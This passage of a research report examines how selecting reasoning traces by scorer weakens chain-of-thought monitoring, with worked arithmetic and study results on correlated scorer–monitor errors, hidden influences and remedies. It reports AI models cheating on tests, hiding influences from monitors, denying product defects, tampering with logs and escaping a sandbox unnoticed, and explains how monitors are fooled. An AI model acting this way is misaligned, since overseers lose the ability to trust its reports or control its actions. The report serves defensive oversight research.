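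If the model learns to reproduce the selected traces exactly, each round of selection and retraining multiplies the odds of disclosure by the survival ratio from the earlier formula. In the invented filtering example, one round of selection lowered the disclosure rate from 50 to 14 per cent. With retraining after each round, the rate would fall to 2.7 per cent after the second round and 0.5 per cent after the third, even with the scorer switched off. Real training reproduces its data only approximately, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect more than its size.

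Many developers select training traces by the final answer alone. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, researchers gave a teacher model eight attempts at each question and trained the student only on traces with correct answers. They judged the results by the student's performance. This kind of filter doesn't directly penalise a model for admitting that it copied an answer from a leaked key, but it accepts copied answers as readily as calculated ones.

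Some methods filter more strictly. *HEAL* (2026), for example, describes a distillation method that uses the known answer to repair the teacher's failed attempts, then removes traces that appear to take shortcuts. *HEAL* acknowledges that some of the remaining traces may be plausible but invalid rationalisations, because the teacher had access to the answer when it wrote them. A student trained on these traces would learn from text written to justify a known answer.

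In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. After training, the student's attention concentrated more on the same sentences as the teacher's. This suggests that the student learned some of the teacher's reasoning structure as well as its wording, although attention alone does not establish which sentences affect the answer.

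The closest measurement of how distillation changes traces comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations of medical exam questions, then used a language model to check each step of the trained model's traces for factual errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
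| Steps with errors | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with errors, where both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Steps with errors, judged by a clinician on a small sample | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The student chose correct answers more often but explained them less well. Errors increased even in traces with correct answers, so keeping only those traces for another round of training would not have solved the problem. A step scorer with enough medical knowledge might remove many of the false steps, which would be an advantage of selecting by step.

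The teacher's traces had errors in only 17.3 per cent of steps, so a developer who inspected the training data would not have anticipated the student's error rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to imitate expert explanations without knowing enough to get the details right. The increase in errors was smaller for larger students, and a much weaker student made fewer errors after training. Jiang and colleagues do not extend the finding to mathematics or general science. The experiment tested whether steps were true, not whether they reflected the model's computation. It also did not use a step scorer to select the training traces.

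No one appears to have trained one copy of a model on traces from a step-level search and another on unselected traces, then compared how often each discloses a hint. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on step scores, but it solved too few problems for the results to show what would happen with a capable model. The effect of training also cannot be inferred from the effect of selection, because the two changed reliance on the clue in opposite directions in the Math Book experiment by Ferreira and colleagues.

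### What developers disclose

Some developers of open models publish how they filter traces for training. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code when it prepared data for R1. For Qwen3, the Qwen team excluded traces that showed guesswork or whose reasoning contradicted the answer. This was reasonable, since a model trained on guesses may learn to guess. But such a filter can remove a trace that admits a guess and keep one that presents the same guess as a confident derivation. Its effect on disclosure is unknown.

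MiniMax trained the reasoning traces of its M1 model against a reward model that favoured length, and had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly as M1 exploited this bias. Accounts of other open models often leave it unclear whether the reward model received the trace or only the output.

Google cites its accidental training run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a rule against such penalties may not cover the choice of training data. A developer could follow it and still train on traces that a step scorer selected, which would pass the scorer's preferences on to the new model.

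## What happens to a monitor that reads selected traces?

Researchers measure a monitor's error rates on a particular set of traces, and those rates can change when a search changes which traces the monitor receives. The main risk is correlated error. If the scorer and the monitor are similar language models that respond to the same signs of good reasoning, bad traces that score well will also tend to pass the monitor.

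Step scorers and monitors may overlap in the text they favour. It is typical to have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Most step scorers are language models too, and developers often use another language model to label their training data. Some step scorers give lower scores to visible corrections, and language-model judges give lower scores to hedges, so both may favour smooth text. This is an inference from how developers build scorers and monitors, and the size of the overlap is unknown.

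### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, of which 100 take a shortcut. A monitor would flag 80 of the 100 and miss 20. The scorer doesn't distinguish shortcuts from honest work, so the search keeps half of each. If the scorer's errors are independent of the monitor's, the search keeps 40 of the shortcuts that the monitor would flag and 10 of those it would miss. If the scorer and the monitor share errors, the search might instead keep 32 and 18.

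| | No selection | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces delivered | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Shortcuts flagged | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| Shortcuts missed | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Share of shortcuts flagged | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Missed shortcuts per 1,000 delivered traces | 20 | 20 | 36 |

The monitor and the number of shortcuts the scorer keeps are the same in both cases, and only the overlap between the scorer's errors and the monitor's differs. As with disclosure in the earlier filtering example, selection multiplies the odds of a miss by a ratio of survival rates, in this case the rate for missed shortcuts divided by the rate for flagged ones. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.4) = 0.56, which is a miss rate of 36 per cent. A ratio of only 1.2, applied in each of ten rounds, would raise the miss rate to 61 per cent. If the scorer instead marked down missed shortcuts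 more than flagged ones, the ratio would be below 1 and the miss rate would fall.

Stronger selection makes the overlap matter more. Suppose every candidate takes the shortcut, and both the score and the monitor's suspicion rating are normally distributed. If the two are unrelated, a monitor that flags 80 per cent of unselected traces also flags 80 per cent of selected ones. If their correlation is −0.5, so that high-scoring traces tend to look less suspicious, the monitor flags 64 per cent of traces selected by best-of-4 and 48 per cent of those selected by best-of-16. At a correlation of −0.8, these figures fall to 51 and 22 per cent.

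The effect also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Mistakes, hidden influences on the answer and harmful intent leave different signs in a trace, and a correctness scorer treats them differently.

### Mistakes

A correctness scorer should help most with mistakes, since developers train it to find them. The selected traces will usually contain fewer mistakes than unselected ones. The remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the scorer couldn't detect, and a similar monitor may miss them too.

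The security study by Li, Ma and colleagues indicates that such mistakes can be hard to catch. Three models analysed code for vulnerabilities. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) then judged each analysis, with access to the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had found incorrect, the jury labelled only 4 incorrect and rated the other 30 partly or fully correct.

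In one of these cases, the model warned that null characters in a string would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The explanation is coherent but wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. All three judges accepted it. A majority vote can't correct an error that all the judges share, and these three came from one developer, though a single case can't establish how often this happens.

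The jury's exact verdicts on DeepSeek-14B matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Under stricter instructions to quote evidence from the code, the jury labelled almost no analysis correct, so leniency was not the only problem. An independent expert with the same materials agreed moderately with the first human labels, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the jury's kappa was about 0.15. Li, Ma and colleagues don't attribute the errors to plausible writing alone, and they expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors.

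The jury did this badly on analyses that no step scorer had selected. A search that favoured convincing explanations could make the jury's task harder, even while reducing the number of wrong analyses.

### Hidden influences

A correctness scorer reveals little about why a model chose an answer. It may remove some influences indirectly, because a hint that leads to wrong answers will often lead to low scores. But an influence that leads to right answers, or to a choice with no right answer, does not itself lower the score. The search will then leave the influence in place, and if mentioning it lowers the score, the search will make it harder to see.

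*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor can find such influences when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. The researchers used difficult classification tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a reasoning trace. They then removed one fact at a time from the prompt and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

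As with planted hints, the difference between the two rates gives a minimum for the share of correct responses that the fact influenced. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct responses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never used either fact in their reasoning, according to a language model whose labels agreed with human ones about 95 per cent of the time on this task. Sex and age also went largely unreported in a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses.

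A further test checked whether the model had added the fact only after completing its reasoning. The researchers inserted the fact into traces written without it, at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, much like the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues found with professors' hints.

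This limits one possible benefit of search, because even if selection favoured steps that the answer depends on, a monitor might not be able to tell what had shaped those steps. Bürger and colleagues studied harmless influences, some of them medically reasonable, in models of up to 31 billion parameters. They suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when the model has to reason about the influence over many consecutive words.

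Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, came close to testing that idea. They gave seven reasoning models tasks that contained an irrelevant detail, such as a passing remark that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. The implicit version mentioned the detail only as an aside, while the explicit version instructed the model to act on it and conceal having done so. The monitor, built on GPT-5, was told exactly which detail to look for. The table gives the share of changed answers or ratings in which the monitor detected the influence.

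| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% | not tested |
| Choice of software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice task, the implicit influence was a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers. The monitor detected it in 5 per cent of changed answers from six of the models, but in 75 per cent of those from Grok 3 Mini.

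The researchers then hid some of the details behind a chain of facts, so that the model had to work out, for example, that an airline's contractor had withheld overtime pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15 facts before they had to write out their reasoning, while 6 were enough for the other models. Written reasoning about the influence helped the monitor considerably. For everyday choices, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent on the details that could be rewritten this way.

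The guidance in the last column was a set of ordinary instructions that a developer might add to keep a model focused on relevant factors. For everyday choices, these instructions barely reduced how often the detail changed the answer, yet detection fell to 5 per cent. Step-level search could have a similar effect if the scorer gives lower scores to remarks that don't advance the task. PRM800K's labellers, for instance, could mark a step as positive only if it was appropriate and made progress. The comparison is indirect because an instruction changes what the model writes, while search only chooses among the steps the model generates.

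### Harmful intent

A plan can be harmful even when its steps are correct. A competent plan to sabotage a program may contain no errors, so a correctness scorer would not be expected to reject it. In mathematics, where most step scorers are used, such plans should seldom arise, and selection will probably have almost no effect on monitoring for them.

The effect is less certain for agents that use tools or write software. A sentence such as "I'll disable the test so nobody notices" doesn't advance the assigned task, so a scorer might rate a candidate that omits it higher. If the model can't act without the plan, removing it could prevent the harm, as when Macar and colleagues removed plans to use compromising emails. But if another candidate leads to the same action without stating the purpose, the search removes the warning without preventing the harm.

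Models often reveal a purpose given to them in a prompt. In the explicit version of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiments, the monitor detected the influence in 60 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the task, despite the instruction to conceal it. Jordan Taylor of AISI said in 2026, as a personal view, that overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading their reasoning. When traces reveal intent this readily, a search also has more evidence to remove. Losing that evidence would matter most where the action itself looks innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

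### What a quiet monitor proves

After a developer adds a search, the monitor may raise fewer alerts. This could mean that the search has removed bad behaviour, or that it has removed the traces in which the monitor could recognise that behaviour.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 traces contain shortcuts. Without selection, and ignoring false alarms, the monitor flags 80 of those 100 traces and misses 20. Two hypothetical scorers each keep 450 of the 900 honest traces and 8 of the 80 shortcut traces that the monitor would flag. The first scorer also keeps 2 of the 20 that the monitor would miss, while the second keeps 10.

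| Per 1,000 delivered traces | No selection | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| Missed shortcuts | 20 | 4 | 21 |

The alert rate falls by almost four-fifths with either scorer. The first scorer also cuts missed shortcuts by a similar proportion, but the second makes them slightly more common, so counting only alerts wouldn't distinguish the two.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found the same ambiguity in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by passing the visible test without solving the problem. In each run, they penalised the model according to one of three monitors, with three runs per monitor. All three monitors had earlier distinguished cheating from honest programs moderately well, scoring between 0.73 and 0.78, where 0.5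 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the reasoning and the code, scored 0.505, so the researchers did not use it in training.

Two of the three monitors estimated how early in the trace the model had settled on its answer. In all six runs with these monitors, the median suspicion score at the end was zero, even though the share of programs that passed the visible test but failed hidden ones ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. Average scores did not track cheating any better, and for one monitor the average was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

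The third monitor read the model's activations. Its score was near zero from the start of training, although at least 95 per cent of the programs cheated in every run. The set-up was at fault, because training took the score at a different point in the text from where the researchers had validated it. A low score may therefore mean that the monitor is not working.

These results come from one small model under a penalty, and a search does not teach a model to lower a monitor's score. Applying them to selection is therefore an inference. The closest parallel is a search that ranks traces by the monitor's own score, because the ranking then guarantees low suspicion. A separate scorer that shares the monitor's errors would have a weaker effect of the same kind. In either case, the evidence has to come from outside the score, as it did for Zhou and Tao, who could distinguish their runs only because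 they had hidden tests. A drop in suspicious wording is equally ambiguous. In a small Google training run, described in a report that Cheng quotes, the model talked about shortcuts less but took more of them without mentioning them.

### How monitorable are frontier models now?

A search can only choose among the traces a model writes, and the newest models' traces are becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

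Omission may matter more than other kinds of control over a trace. Across the twelve models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, those better at adding content or changing the style of their reasoning on request tended to be easier to monitor, but those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor.

Developers report a similar decline. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes Astra as better-performing but harder to monitor. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors asked developers to disclose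 such changes.

OpenAI has since examined possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), using two indirect measures, a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its control over what it writes. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved that ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase that control. Both measures are imperfect, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

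Being watched can also change what a model writes. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was present. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. Tests of the effect of search under such conditions may not show how the model writes in ordinary use.

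Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace monitoring its traces. AISI's monitor checked only actions in its weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can do. There, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of all runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

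AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

How much a search can affect disclosure also depends on how openly the model writes. Suppose a scorer makes traces that admit a shortcut half as likely to survive as those that don't. A model that discloses 90 per cent of its shortcuts would fall to 82 per cent, one that discloses 50 per cent to 33, and one that discloses 10 per cent to 5. The drop in percentage points is largest when a model discloses about half the time, and relatively small when it already discloses almost nothing.

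## How can search be run so that its traces stay useful for oversight?

A developer can change how strongly the search acts on the scores, what the scorer checks, what the search records, or how the model writes its traces. Most tests of these remedies measured accuracy. Researchers have measured the effect on monitoring only for remedies that retrain the model or examine its activations, and none of those tests used a step scorer to select the traces.

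| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What researchers have measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | Scorer errors shared by similar prefixes | Accuracy | Under 0.3 per cent more running time |
| Caution | High scores for unusual responses | Accuracy | A second network to train and run |
| Random acceptance with voting | Picking the top-scoring step every time | Accuracy | About 26 times the text of one trace |
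| Stopping earlier | Total selection pressure | Accuracy | Labelled problems to find the stopping point |
| Program-checked steps | False steps that score well | Accuracy and share of verified steps | A translation and a solver call for every step |
| Logs of discarded branches | Evidence lost in the search | Running costs | Much more text for a monitor to read |
| Separate monitor and scorer | Errors shared by the two | Nothing | More flagged responses to review |
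| Training for monitorability | Uninformative traces | Monitorability, without search | Further training and longer traces |
| Activation probes | Dependence on wording | Detection, without search | Access to the model's activations |

### Selecting less aggressively

Ordinary beam search can fill up with near copies of one prefix, which share the scorer's errors and so can fail together. Joo and Klabjan, whose theorem describes how noisy scores mislead greedy selection, propose a rule called maximin search that penalises this redundancy. It looks for the set of prefixes with the highest value of

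J = (sum of the scores) − β × √(sum of the similarities).

The similarity of two prefixes lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how close they are in the scorer's internal representation. The sum counts each pair twice and also includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and β = 0 gives ordinary beam search.

Suppose the model proposes three first steps for the ticket problem, and the search can keep two:

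- A: "Six tickets cost 6 × 40 = 240 euros." Score 0.92.
- A2: "The full price is 40 × 6 = 240 euros." Score 0.91.
- B: "With the discount, one ticket costs 40 − 10 = 30 euros." Score 0.88.

A and A2 have a similarity of 0.9, B has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, and β is 0.3.

| Pair kept | Sum of scores | Sum of similarities | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A2 | 1.83 | 3.8 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
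| A and B | 1.80 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 1.36 |
| A2 and B | 1.79 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 1.35 |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and A2, while maximin search keeps A and B. Maximin search would keep B at any score above 0.77, but it would drop the false step about paying for 5.75 tickets, which scored 0.31. If the search keeps only one prefix, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the rule has no effect.

The penalty assumes that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors. If β correctly limits the size and roughness of those errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain. J is then the lowest true value the set could have, and the rule maximises it. With 64 candidates and 16 places there are almost 500 trillion possible sets, so the program builds a good set step by step and then tries swapping single prefixes. With 16 candidates, this added 0.27 per cent to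 the running time.

Maximin search's reported improvement of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary step-level beam search is relative, and it comes largely from competition exams on which accuracy was very low. On one exam, accuracy rose from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent, which is a relative gain of 88 per cent but only about two more problems out of 30. On MATH, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The relative gains in the published results table average only 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the model and budget. Maximin search was still best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. Under the same random errors, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4 per cent.

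Joo and Klabjan did not examine what the selected traces disclosed. A varied beam might keep a prefix that discloses a shortcut alongside one that doesn't. But if the two differed by only a single clause, the rule would treat them as near duplicates. Either way, the user receives only one trace at the end.

Caution, a method for best-of-N, instead penalises responses that are unlike those the reward model usually handles. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The prediction is worse for unusual responses, so the program subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score before choosing one. Training the network requires sampled responses but no labels, and the network can run in parallel with the reward model.

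On school-level word problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 samples. With caution, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and fell to 81.1 per cent. On difficult tasks outside mathematics, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent without caution and from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent with it. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar response worked even better there, as accuracy fell only from 22.9 to 22.1 per cent.

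Caution shifts selection back towards text the model usually writes, which should limit how far the delivered traces drift. However, it also favours familiar formats. In one example, it moved a long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer lacked the required ending. If a model seldom admits to taking shortcuts, caution might also lower the ranking of traces that contain such admissions.

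Another option is to let the scores influence each choice without fully deciding it. In the method that Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, describe, the model proposes one step at a time and the program accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α.

V is the estimated chance that the step is correct, Q is the estimated chance that the trace will reach the right answer, and α sets how strictly the program applies these estimates. After rejecting five steps, the program picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher estimates. It builds five traces independently and returns their most common answer.

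With α = 1 and exact estimates, this method would approximate sampling the model's traces and discarding only the wrong ones. Among correct traces, those that admit to taking a shortcut would then be as common as they are when the model writes without search. This would help oversight, but tuning for accuracy can undermine it by favouring a higher α. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 59.5 per cent with α = 1 and 63.1 per cent with α = 10. At α = 10, a step with a combined estimate of 0.8 is about 1,000 times as likely to be accepted on each proposal as one with 0.4, compared with twice as likely at α = 1. In practice, the limit of five proposals weakens this preference.

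The best setting generated about 15,000 tokens per problem, compared with 587 for a single trace. Voting among 25 unguided traces used about as many tokens and reached 56.2 per cent. Beam search with step scores alone reached 46.0 per cent, slightly less than a single trace, and got worse with larger budgets on two benchmarks outside the scorer's training domain.

A system that votes among five traces can give all five to a monitor, though Fadeeva and colleagues did not test monitoring. If each trace has an independent 30 per cent chance of disclosing a shortcut, at least one will do so 83 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest traces would raise at least one false alarm on 23 per cent of honest sets of five.

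The simplest way to reduce selection pressure is to sample fewer candidates or stop the search earlier. Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for producing responses that beat the model's usual ones, although too large an N can still lead to reward hacking. Finding the right N requires problems with trusted answers or ratings, and the best N for accuracy may not be the best for disclosure.

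A small N still limits how much disclosure can be lost. Suppose every trace takes a shortcut, half disclose it, and the scorer always ranks those below the rest. Best-of-N then returns a trace with a disclosure only if all N traces contain one. The disclosure rate falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent with two samples, 6 per cent with four, and practically zero with 16. This is the lowest rate any scorer can cause by choosing once among N traces, but repeating the choice at every step can lower it further.

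### Checking steps with programs and proofs

A formal check can reject a false step however convincing it looks. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use such checks to guide a search on logic questions. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a step in three parts: the facts it uses, any unstated background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and a conclusion.
2. A language model translates the step into formal logic.
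3. A solver combines the facts with the opposite of the conclusion. If this produces a contradiction, the conclusion follows from the facts.
4. The program scores the step on this result and on whether its facts come from the question and its background knowledge is acceptable.
5. If the score is too low, the model receives a short description of the error and tries again from that point.

The program saves the result of every check in a log. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent. The share of unverified steps, meaning those that failed the check, also fell for most combinations of model and benchmark, as expected when the search selects steps that pass. But on one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 54.6 per cent even though its share of unverified steps fell from 46 to 16 per cent.

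Other systems apply formal checks at different points. *Safe* (2025) checks each step of a finished mathematical solution in the proof language Lean 4. It gives one of four results, depending on whether a model can translate the step and whether an automated prover can resolve it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) places a formal version of each step and the verifier's result inside the trace, so a human reader could also inspect both.

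Like step scorers, these checks can't establish where an answer came from. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts any Lean command without an error as a verified step, even if it doesn't help complete the proof.

The formal proof may also bear little relation to the written reasoning. In one experiment, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) had a model write a full Lean proof after each trace. Few attempts succeeded, and the successful proofs were usually a single automated command that barely resembled the trace.

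In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) found a similar mismatch when they trained small models to write explanations containing claims that a program could check. In a test on code, the claims were correct but the surrounding text described unrelated algorithms.

Program checks could also remove useful information. In LogicTrack, a step gets no credit for verification if repeated attempts to translate it fail. A remark such as "I took this from the answer key" may have no natural translation into the logic of the problem, so the search might reject it even though it is true. A developer could avoid this by scoring only the mathematical claims. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and verified steps, so the effect on disclosure is unknown.

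### Keeping what the search discards

A log of rejected candidates would preserve evidence that the selected trace lacks. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) stores every scored reasoning step in git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Each entry records the step's text, its score and the step it continues from, and stays in the log even if the search abandons that branch. A reviewer can reconstruct the reasoning at any point or compare a successful branch with a failed one line by line.

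Shekar and colleagues tested the system mainly for accuracy, but they also used it to check their own experiment for leaked answers and found none. They did not test whether a monitor could use the log to catch misbehaviour.

Writing an entry took about 15 milliseconds with git and half a millisecond with a plain text file. A search with 48 candidates at each of ten steps would create 480 entries. Saving them one after another would take about seven seconds with git or a quarter of a second with a text file.

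Reading the log would take more work than reading the delivered trace, because the log could contain up to 48 times as many steps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an auditor that compares branches only where they diverge, which could reduce the work. The method is designed to find correct answers, and its criteria favour concise reasoning, so a monitor for misbehaviour would need different criteria.

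A monitor could also read a random sample of candidates from the first round. The model writes these before any selection, so they show how it tends to begin, including any attempts to copy a leaked answer that are missing from the delivered trace.

Comparing candidates with delivered traces could show what the search filters out. If the monitor flags 9 per cent of first-round candidates but only 2 per cent of those the search keeps, the search is removing suspicious text, though not necessarily misconduct. A discarded branch is weaker evidence than a delivered one, because it ends before the model acts on it and the model might have changed course.

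### Keeping the monitor's criteria out of the scorer

Steering the search away from traces that the monitor flags would select for the monitor's mistakes. Suppose every trace for some question takes a shortcut and the monitor flags 80 per cent of them. If the search discards flagged traces and resamples until one passes, it needs five attempts on average and always returns a shortcut that the monitor missed. If it instead stops at the first flag and sends the case to a person, the person sees 80 per cent of the cases.

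The scorer and monitor should also differ enough that they don't make the same mistakes. Using different base models and training data may help, although nobody has measured by how much. But keeping the two separate leaves suspicious traces among the candidates and gives people more flagged responses to review. Giving the scorer information about hidden influences is a possible compromise. When Ferreira and colleagues did this, the selected responses relied less on a forbidden clue but didn't disclose it more often.

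The same caution applies to feedback during the search. In LogicTrack, the model receives a description of why its step failed, which is reasonable when the check concerns logic. But if the feedback described what a monitor checks for, the model could adjust its wording within a single trace, even with fixed weights.

### Training the model to write more informative traces

A developer could also train the model to write more informative traces before running any search. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, as a separate stage after ordinary training. They derive a reward for each trace from I(O;Z|X), the information a trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives.

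For each prompt *x*, the model writes several traces and an output after each one. The reward for trace *z* with output *o* is

r = (1/L) × [ln P(o|x,z) − ln P̄(o|x)].

L is the output's length in tokens, and P̄ is its average probability across all the traces sampled for the prompt. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the output's probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.275) = 1.07. If the probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero, because the trace gives no information about which output will follow.

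Training also caps rewards at the 75th percentile for each prompt, so that it concentrates on the less informative traces, and limits how much the outputs that follow a given trace may differ from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings that predict the output but don't inform a reader. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so the model isn't trained to satisfy any particular monitor.

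In the first experiment, the researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. A language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On hard science questions, the shortening lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for monitorability then raised it to about 3.66, recovering 56.3 per cent of the loss, while keeping 80.2 per cent of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6 per cent of the loss and kept 72.5 per cent of the savings.

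The second experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that often cheated on programming tests and concealed it. The monitor's detection rate for cheating programs rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, while its false-positive rate rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. The table converts these average rates into counts for 1,000 programs.

| Per 1,000 programs | Before training | After training with the limit | After training without the limit |
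|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs | 863 | 266 | 107 |
| Cheating programs flagged | 12 | 99 | 58 |
| Cheating programs missed | 851 | 167 | 49 |
| Other programs flagged | 4 | 29 | 179 |
| Programs that solved the problem | 112 | 486 | 207 |

The number of missed cheating programs fell by about 80 per cent, mostly because the model cheated less. If the model had cheated as often as before, the monitor would still have missed 540 cheating programs at the new detection rate. Training without the limit left even fewer missed cases but produced many more false alarms and fewer correct programs.

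In a third experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Training reduced explicit denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of responses about defective products and raised the share of these denials that the monitor detected from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent.

The method also helped models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, two text monitors became better at predicting from a partial trace whether the response would be safe. There is weaker evidence that the answers came to depend more on the traces. On hard science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 41.9 to 45.5 per cent at most. That rise could be due to chance, and the traces also became longer.

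Anwar and colleagues note that most of their tests used models with deliberately created failures, so the gains may not carry over to stronger agents whose failures occur naturally. A search could still discard the more informative traces, because training gives the search more of them to choose from but doesn't change how the scorer ranks them. The extra information may also be irrelevant to the monitor.

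Jia and colleagues change the structure of training instead of the reward, so that more of a shortcut's influence passes through the written reasoning. They report that this makes shortcuts more transparent.

### Checking activations as well as text

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate a property, such as whether the model is cheating. It can detect an influence that is missing from the trace. In the ticket problem, a probe might detect that the model used the leaked key even when the key does not appear in the written calculation.

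Some evidence suggests that probes can detect misconduct when text monitors can't. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes still detected most cheating by open models after a text monitor had stopped working. In the safety tests by Anwar and colleagues, a probe's balanced accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71.4 to 80.2 per cent after training for monitorability, while that of the better of the two text monitors rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent.

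A probe can also work while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations from the model's last four layers throughout the reasoning. A search program could use the same approach to check discarded branches without waiting for a complete answer.

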